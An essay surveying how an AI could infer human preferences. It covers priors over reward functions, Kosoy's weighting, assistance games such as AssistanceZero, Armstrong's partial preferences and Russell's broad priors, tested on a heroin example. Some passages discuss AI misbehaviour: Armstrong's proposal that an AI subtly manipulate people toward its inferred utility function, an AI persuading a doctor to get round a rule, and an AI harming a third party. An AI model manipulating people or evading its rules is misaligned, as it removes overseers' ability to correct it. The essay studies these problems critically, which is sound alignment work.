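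The paper acknowledges that inaction may be the only policy that passes when a person's possible selves disagree strongly. Inaction is the only policy that passes in Bob's case. An AI following this rule couldn't persuade anyone to try strawberries if their present self rated the experience below being left alone. It also couldn't press someone to accept treatment for heroin dependence if they rated treatment below inaction while dependent, however grateful they would be afterwards.

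These difficulties arise even when the AI already knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it, as Carroll and colleagues assume. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. An AI that also had to learn these reward functions would need a prior over how preferences change and a view of which changes it is allowed to cause.

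## Proposals for constraining the prior

An AI needs a prior over what people want, whatever rule it follows about changing them, and researchers have proposed several ways to narrow that prior. Four false hypotheses about one person's reward function make a useful test of these proposals. The person has coffee at breakfast, skips the run after work and smokes in the evening, but would like to run and to stop smoking. Their true reward function, R, gives 1 for each choice that fits those wishes.

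The first false hypothesis is a constant reward function, under which the person wants nothing. The second, R_π, rewards them for whatever they do. The third is −R, the negative of their true reward function R, under which they want the opposite of what they really want. Under the fourth, R_H, they want heroin. A good constraint should give these four hypotheses little influence on the AI and give R a lot.

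### Margins and the size of rewards

Ng and Russell's margin condition selects the reward function under which the observed choices beat the alternatives by the most. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the aim is a function that captures something meaningful about the task and separates desired policies from undesired ones. With two options per choice, the margin is the reward for the chosen option minus the reward for the other. The table gives the sum of the three margins and the probability of all three choices if the person is noisily rational with β = 5.

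| Hypothesis | Total margin | Probability of the three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 0 | 12.5% |
| R_π | 3 | 98% |
| −R | 1 | 0.7% |
| R_H | 0 | 12.5% |
| R (true) | −1 | 0.004% |

R_H does as well as the constant function because none of the three choices involves heroin. R_π easily does best. The margin condition requires every observed choice to be the best one available, so it also rules out R, under which the person gets two of the three wrong. It rules out −R too, because the coffee choice is not the best one under −R.

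The penalty for large rewards doesn't help. Suppose each option the person chose is worth k, from 0 to 1, and the others are worth nothing. The total margin is 3k, and a penalty of λ per unit of reward comes to 3λk. The best value of k is therefore 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1, so increasing the penalty switches the method from R_π to the constant function and never makes it choose R.

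The method does poorly here, but it wasn't built for this task. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes optimal behaviour, and if someone always does what is best for them, there is no reason to distinguish R_π from R on the choices they have made. The difference matters when the AI is supposed to help with mistakes. Researchers have since largely replaced margin methods with methods that assume noisy rationality, but these have the same difficulty. In the table, −R is about 150 times as likely as R, because the person follows −R in two choices out of three.

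The priors in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* could correct for this only if they favoured R. The paper's uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian priors can't do so when centred on zero, because they give rewards of −1 and 1 the same probability. R, −R and R_π each have three rewards of size 1, so they start with equal probability.

A Laplacian prior favours the constant function, but a little evidence outweighs this. If the prior divides a function's probability density by e, about 2.7, for each unit of reward the function contains, the constant function starts out about 20 times as probable as R_π. Each day of coffee, no run and a cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of R_π by nearly 8. The constant function is therefore still more probable after one day, but after two the odds favour R_π by about 3 to 1.

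These priors are more useful against R_H, because its influence comes from a single very large reward. In the original heroin case, R_N contains rewards of 1 and −10, whose absolute values sum to 11, while those in R_H are 1 and 100, which sum to 101. The same Laplacian prior therefore makes R_H less probable than R_N by a factor of e^90, or about 10^39. The AI gives heroin only if the probability of R_H is above 10%, so R_H has no practical effect. Raising the reward for heroin to a million would reduce the influence of R_H further, because its probability would fall much faster than its reward grew.

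The protection depends on what the designer considers a normal size for a reward. If the prior divided the density by e for every 50 units instead of every unit, R_H would still be one-sixth as probable as R_N. R_H would then have a probability of 14%, and the AI would give heroin. A prior that favors small rewards also assigns low probability to anything being terrible. Under the stricter prior, the hypothesis that heroin is worth −1,000 is far less probable than R_H.

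Ramachandran and Amir's other priors are less suitable here. R_H fits their prior for planning problems almost perfectly, because it has a single highly rewarded goal. Under their prior for adventure games, similar situations tend to have similar rewards. This could make R_H less probable if the AI groups heroin with other addictive drugs, but more probable if it groups heroin with coffee and chocolate as sources of pleasure. The designer would have to choose the grouping.

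### Kosoy's weighting

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposes judging a utility function by how hard it is to satisfy as well as by how simple it is. In the form she presented in a talk, the weight of a utility function U, given a person's policy π, is

P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. The denominator is the probability that a randomly chosen policy π′ does at least as well by U as the person does. U gains weight when this probability is low, because the person is then unlikely to have done so well by coincidence. If almost any policy would do as well, the person's behaviour is no evidence that they are pursuing U.

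The three daily choices allow eight policies. If each is equally likely, the denominator is the share of the eight that do at least as well as the person. The table gives this share for the person in the test and for someone who behaves identically but actually wants to have coffee, skip the run and smoke.

| Hypothesis | Someone who does exactly what they want | The person who wants to run and stop smoking |
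|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| R_π | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| True reward negated | 8/8 | 4/8 |
| R_H | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| True reward | 1/8 | 7/8 |

The weighting works well for the person who does what they want. The constant function and the negated reward get no extra weight, since every policy scores at least as high under them as the person's own. The true reward and R_π are both weighted up by a factor of 8, but in this case they are the same function.

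The results are poor for the other person. Only one of their three choices fits their true reward, and only one of the eight possible policies would do worse by it. The negated reward gets twice the credit of a constant function, while the true reward gets barely more than a constant function. But three choices, two of them failures, are misleading, because most people also eat, sleep indoors and stay out of traffic. Suppose we add seven such choices and the person gets them all right, making eight out of ten. Only 56 of the 1,024 possible policies do at least as well by the true reward, while 1,013 do at least as well by its negative, so the true reward gets about 18 times as much credit as its negative.

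R_π still gets a larger boost, because only one policy in 1,024 follows it perfectly. The true reward overtakes it if its description is at least six bits shorter. This is plausible, since a description of R_π has to include the person's lapses and a description of the true reward doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the description of their reasonable pair to be so long because it contains a planner that reproduces every lapse. Kosoy's weighting needs no such planner, because a mistake lowers the person's score without having to be described.

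The distribution from which random policies are drawn matters more as the record of behavior grows. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits can reproduce everything a person does, and the person makes 3,000 yes-or-no choices. If all policies are equally likely, a random policy has a 2^−3,000 chance of matching the person exactly, while R_π takes only about 1,000 bits to describe. R_π then has a weight of about 2^2,000, and every further choice makes the problem worse. Kosoy therefore uses a simplicity prior over policies too. This gives the person's own policy a probability of about 2^−1,000, so the denominator can't fall below that, and the two factors for R_π roughly cancel, leaving a weight of about 1. A 200-bit utility function that a random policy has only a 2^−700 chance of satisfying as well as the person does would have a weight of 2^500.

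Kosoy develops the idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which proposes a measure of how agent-like a policy is. A policy scores highly if some utility function and some set of initial beliefs together explain it well without being contrived. She interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A utility function that merely rewards the observed policy typically fails this test, and she concludes, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour can reveal what an agent wants. A related method, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* attributes to Orseau and colleagues, combines a simplicity prior over utility functions with the hypothesis that the observed system is "just a device", so the AI doesn't have to attribute a goal to a system that has none.

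Both approaches still need a bridging assumption. Kosoy's is that people are much better than chance at getting what they want, which seems true of most of life but least true where people most need help. The assumption also doesn't distinguish between similar goals. Suppose U₁ rewards certain chemical states in the brain, and U₂ rewards what people would call happiness after thinking about it, which excludes lying in a vat on drugs. An ordinary life does well on both compared with random behaviour, so the denominators are similar. If U₁ takes 20 fewer bits to describe, it gets about a million times the weight. The behaviour of someone who has never touched heroin doesn't support R_H, but it does strongly support U₁, which an AI could satisfy with heroin.

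Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would nearly determine its utility function. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she accepted that this was false as stated, because setting the reward to zero after an action the agent never takes does not change its best policy. She listed possible repairs. The same problem arises with heroin. Someone who never takes it shows that a dose is worth less to them than the alternative, but not whether it is worth −10 or −1,000, which an AI would need to know to weigh that harm against another.

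Kosoy also points out that an AI using this method can presumably infer a utility function almost perfectly only from an agent that is already close to ideal, and such an agent needs no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She suggests that the AI's greater computing power could provide the necessary advantage, but this is still a research problem. The complexity K is also impossible to compute exactly. In a comment in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls the unbounded version a toy model and says that a realistic one should account for the computation required.

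Her protocol serves the person as they were just before the AI existed, so the AI has no incentive to change their preferences afterwards, much as in the counterfactual construction. But a person who was dependent on heroin at that moment would still have a policy that R_H explains well, since few random policies would find the drug every day.

### Learning the prior from examples

Recent work on assistance games mostly doesn't address how to choose the prior. Lazarski and Fisac assume an initial distribution over goals that both players know. In the class of games they study, a person can communicate and achieve any of the goals whatever the robot believed at the start, which makes the result less sensitive to the prior. But this requires every goal to have some action that distinguishes it from the others, and someone still has to list the goals.

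Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid averaging over a prior by judging their algorithms against the best pair of policies for the rounds that took place. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since the algorithms approach only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that pair's total reward. The researchers prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The comparison also assumes that the human and the assistant share a reward function, so it doesn't help decide what that function should contain.

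Laidlaw and colleagues had to specify an actual distribution over goals for AssistanceZero because they wanted an assistant that could handle realistic goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has more than 10^400. In it, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, including air. At the start of each game, the researchers draw a goal from a dataset of houses and show it to the human player but not to the assistant. A block that brings the structure closer to the goal earns 1 point, and one that takes it further away loses 1.

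If the assistant treated all 10^400 goals as equally likely, most of what the person does would be useless as evidence about the rest of the house. Real houses are much more regular than that. The assistant learns these regularities from the training houses, and the researchers tested it on houses it hadn't seen. It can dig a foundation after seeing its outline, or work out the shape of a roof and finish it while the person builds elsewhere. When it made the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

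The table shows results with a simulated human. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the version shown is the best of several the researchers tried.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

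Basic PPO contributed nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero does better because its neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next actions, and a separate search uses these predictions to plan. In a study with real players, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human, and much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, the way developers first train chatbots.

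These results show that a learned prior can work at a scale where nobody could write one by hand. They provide less evidence about harmful hypotheses, because the form of the reward had already excluded them. Every goal is a house, so a constant reward is impossible. The reward depends only on the blocks, so it cannot be R_π, which would reward the person's moves themselves. No single house can represent a negated goal, which would reward replacing a correct block with any of the nine wrong types. Nothing can resemble R_H either, because the researchers made every correct block worth 1 point under every goal, which in effect normalised the stakes before the assistant learned anything.

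Laidlaw and colleagues could treat each house in the dataset as a goal, because the goal in the game is whatever house they give the player. There is no comparable dataset of what people want from life. Developers have records of what people did, but they can use these as examples of what people want only by assuming how actions relate to wants. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to build a model of how people play. Their best one combined planning with imitation of human players, so it could copy some human habits without explaining them.

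An AI could instead learn a prior from many people and apply it to someone new. Suppose it assumes, as before, that 90% of those who want heroin would ask for it and 10% of the others would. If 14% of a large group ask, it concludes that 5% want heroin. It then assigns R_H a probability of 5% for the next person, which is below the 10% threshold, so it offers ordinary help. But if 20% ask because some of the group have already become dependent, it concludes that 12.5% want heroin, since 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 87.5% = 20%. This is above the threshold, so it gives the drug to someone it has never observed.

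Data from more people would make this estimate more precise but not more accurate. If the planner were unknown, the extra data also wouldn't rule out the degenerate hypotheses, because the single short rule "everyone wants to do exactly what they do" fits the whole group as well as it fits one person.

Language models could supply information about people's wants and mistakes that records of choices lack. People often write about both, and a model's training text will include reports that smokers often wish they could stop and that people in withdrawal ask for things they regret. A designer could have a language model list what a person might want, assign a probability to each item, and then update those probabilities on the person's behaviour. Such a prior would give little weight to the constant function, to R_π or to −R, because hardly anyone describes people in those terms. It would probably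 also assign a low probability to R_H for someone who had never taken heroin.

Using this knowledge assumes that people's descriptions of one another are roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that such descriptions differ between cultures. A model trained mostly on American writing would therefore bring American explanations into the prior. Further training on user feedback could change those explanations, since Törnberg and colleagues produced models with different political answers just by changing the mix of users.

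The AI also has to interpret language. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which Rohin Shah summarises in his newsletter, notes that people mean more than they literally say. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee probably believes that reasonably priced coffee is available nearby. If it isn't, the AI should check with them before walking a hundred miles or spending hundreds of dollars. A language model may be good at such inferences. But if the person asks for heroin, the AI also has to decide whether the request expresses what they want, and a prior taken from text can only reflect what writers have thought about such cases.

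### Stating the normative assumptions

Armstrong's own programme makes these judgements explicit. Since behaviour isn't enough to establish preferences, he proposes to look for them in people's mental models of the world. His basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich instead of poor and wanting to avoid an alley because of the risk of being mugged. The AI would collect a huge number of these, including ones it infers a person would have in situations they have never faced, and combine them into a single utility function for that person at a given time.

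The designer sets the rules for combining preferences. Preferences about the world have weights, which meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) can change. Some meta-preferences conflict. For example, someone may want their moral views to be simple but also want to preserve the complexity of what they value. Armstrong therefore starts from a default way of combining preferences and allows meta-preferences to modify it only in specified ways, so that a wish for simplicity can't keep reinforcing itself. He handles false beliefs separately. If a person wants to date someone because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI serves the wish for happiness and respect, and steers them away from the relationship if their expectation is wrong.

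This approach deals directly with the constant function, R_π and −R. The person in the test compares smoking with not smoking and prefers not smoking, so their mental model contradicts all three hypotheses. R_H is harder to deal with. Someone who has never taken heroin has no partial preference for it, but someone dependent on it has a strong one, and perhaps also a meta-preference against wanting it. The outcome depends on the relative weights of these preferences, which the designer must choose.

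The programme is far from an algorithm. Reading partial preferences from a brain requires a way to tell what a person's thoughts refer to, and extending them to new situations may be harder still. One commenter said he valued positive conscious experience but couldn't tell which physical systems have it, and doubted that ordinary machine learning could extend this preference for him. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this, and said the difficulty lay in the first step, defining what the concept refers to. Another commenter argued that people have no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against, because preferences exist only relative to some model of a person. On this view, the designer can only try to model people as they would want to be modelled.

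Armstrong accepts that the result will be a compromise and aims for a utility function that is adequate rather than elegant. He argues that even a rough approximation would avoid obvious disasters. For example, an AI might work out that people dislike pain and that relationships sometimes cause it, but if people can see that total loneliness would be a terrible solution, a very intelligent AI should see that too. This argument assumes that the AI is trying to approximate the right procedure. In the heroin case, an AI may understand that people object to its plan and still not treat the objection as decisive.

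Armstrong also argues that many people would reject an AI's account of their true preferences simply because it came from a machine. He therefore suggests that if the designer is confident that the utility function is safe, the AI could subtly manipulate people towards it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. The objection is strong, because an AI allowed to change people until they agree with its conclusion also removes the evidence that the conclusion was wrong.

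*The Specification Trap* objects to starting with a normative framework and using data to fill in the details, arguing that this moves the gap between "is" and "ought" elsewhere without closing it. Its example is the assumption in assistance games that a person's values take the form of a utility function, which it calls a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. The same argument applies to the prior. No observation of behaviour justifies a designer's decision to give −R almost no probability, or to give a refusal before the first dose more weight than a request after it.

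The paper adds that values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, a view it takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. An AI could keep several objectives and consider only policies that no alternative beats on all of them. To act, it would still have to pick one of these policies by weighting the objectives, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time. Kosoy takes the opposite view of human inconsistency, pointing out that people who learn that their choices are irrational often change them. This suggests that the choices reflected limited information or computing power rather than what the people fundamentally valued.

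The objection is logically correct, and Armstrong would accept it, since he and Mindermann started from the same gap. But some assumptions are less doubtful than others. Almost nobody who saw the person in the test would defend −R, so a designer can reject it with confidence. The designer should be much less sure about how far an AI should push that person to run, because reasonable people could disagree about it.

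More practically, *The Specification Trap* warns that an assumption can be sensible when the designer makes it but fail later because of what the AI does. For example, a designer may assume that explicit consent shows what a user wants. But if the AI becomes part of people's daily lives and wins their trust, they may consent to things they would otherwise have refused. The paper therefore objects mainly to specifications that have stopped changing, and favours ones that people keep revising. But Armstrong and colleagues showed that a learning process that people can revise while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

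### Broad priors and people who want harmful things

The discussion so far has assumed that R_H, the hypothesis that the person wants heroin, is false. But some people do want heroin, and British doctors prescribe it, as diamorphine, to some patients in severe pain. Other people want to hurt someone. If a designer excluded every harmful want from the prior, the AI would be wrong about all of these people.

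Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that an AI should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. Shah describes his suggested solution, in which the AI starts with relatively simple hypotheses about what people want and adds more when these no longer explain the evidence well. In the end it may fall back on a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but that it may take too much computation and that it isn't clear how the prior would handle preferences that change over time.

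The four test hypotheses suggest a third difficulty. A universal prior includes all four and, because it is a simplicity prior, favours the short ones. If the AI adds hypotheses when the existing ones explain behaviour badly, it will tend to add ones that explain it well, and R_π explains it better than any other. Russell's method would therefore still need a good account of human mistakes, so that the AI could explain the cigarette without concluding that the person wants to smoke. Russell does call for research into how preferences lead to behaviour, with help from psychology and neuroscience.

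Shah is more optimistic than Russell's critics. He thinks an AI with a reasonable prior should learn that people don't like being killed and do like being happy, and he considers it quite a strong claim that nobody can construct such a prior. He also notes that the AI could go wrong if its model of the evidence, rather than its prior, were incorrect. An incorrect model of the evidence is the more serious danger in the heroin case, because just two requests raised the probability of R_H from 5% to 81%.

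Excluding R_H would prevent that mistake but cause another. Suppose the AI considers only R_N and R_P, the hypothesis that the person is in pain and would be happier with a safer drug. It gives R_P a prior of 10% and assumes 90% of people in pain would ask for heroin, as would 10% of other people. If someone who simply wants heroin asks for it three times, the AI becomes 99% certain they are in pain. It will keep offering painkillers, and nothing the person says can lead it to the right explanation.

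Excluding malicious preferences from the prior could lead an AI to help its user hurt someone else. If the AI gives no probability to the hypothesis that Harriet wants to harm Ivan, it has to find an innocent explanation when she asks where he lives and when he will be alone, such as that she is planning a surprise party. Russell's case for a broad prior is convincing on this point, because an AI has to be able to suspect malice to avoid helping with it.

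However, believing that a person wants something doesn't oblige an AI to provide it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats a person's utility as their own well-being plus a term for how much they care about others:

U_Harriet = w_Harriet + c × w_Ivan

Here w is a person's well-being, and c is positive if Harriet is kind to Ivan, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if she is malicious. The economist John Harsanyi held that goodwill towards one person creates no duty to help them hurt another. Russell follows him in thinking that designers may reasonably have the AI ignore malice.

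Counting Ivan's interests as well isn't always enough to protect him. Suppose Harriet's plan would reduce his well-being by 10 without affecting her own, and c, the weight she gives his well-being, is −0.5. She gains 5 and he loses 10, so an AI that adds up their utilities refuses to help. If c is −2, she gains 20, and the AI helps her. Sufficiently intense malice therefore determines the AI's choice for the same reason that a large enough reward for heroin did. If the AI instead treats every negative c as zero, Harriet's gain disappears and the total is −10 however malicious she is.

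This rule requires the AI to separate Harriet's malice, which it should ignore, from her concern for her own well-being, which it should serve. Again, the AI can't do this from her behaviour alone, which shows only the two combined. If she wants a better car than Ivan's, she may enjoy good cars or she may enjoy his envy.

Disregarding malice also doesn't stop an AI from harming others through indifference. In an example from the book, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her AI arranges for him to be even later. Russell doubts that laws could prevent this, because a superintelligent AI would find legal but antisocial actions. An AI that served everyone equally would avoid the problem, but it might leave its owner to help people in greater need, and then nobody would buy it. Shah is less worried about loopholes, because he thinks that if everyone had their own AI, people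 might go on enforcing social norms against each other much as they do now.

None of this settles what the AI should do when R_H is true, because heroin harms the person who wants it. A designer could keep R_H in the prior and forbid the AI to supply heroin without a doctor's approval. The AI could then recognise that someone wants the drug and tell them about treatment, without having to assume that they want something else. But the rule would have to hold even when the AI expects a reward of 100 for getting round it, for instance by persuading the doctor to approve.
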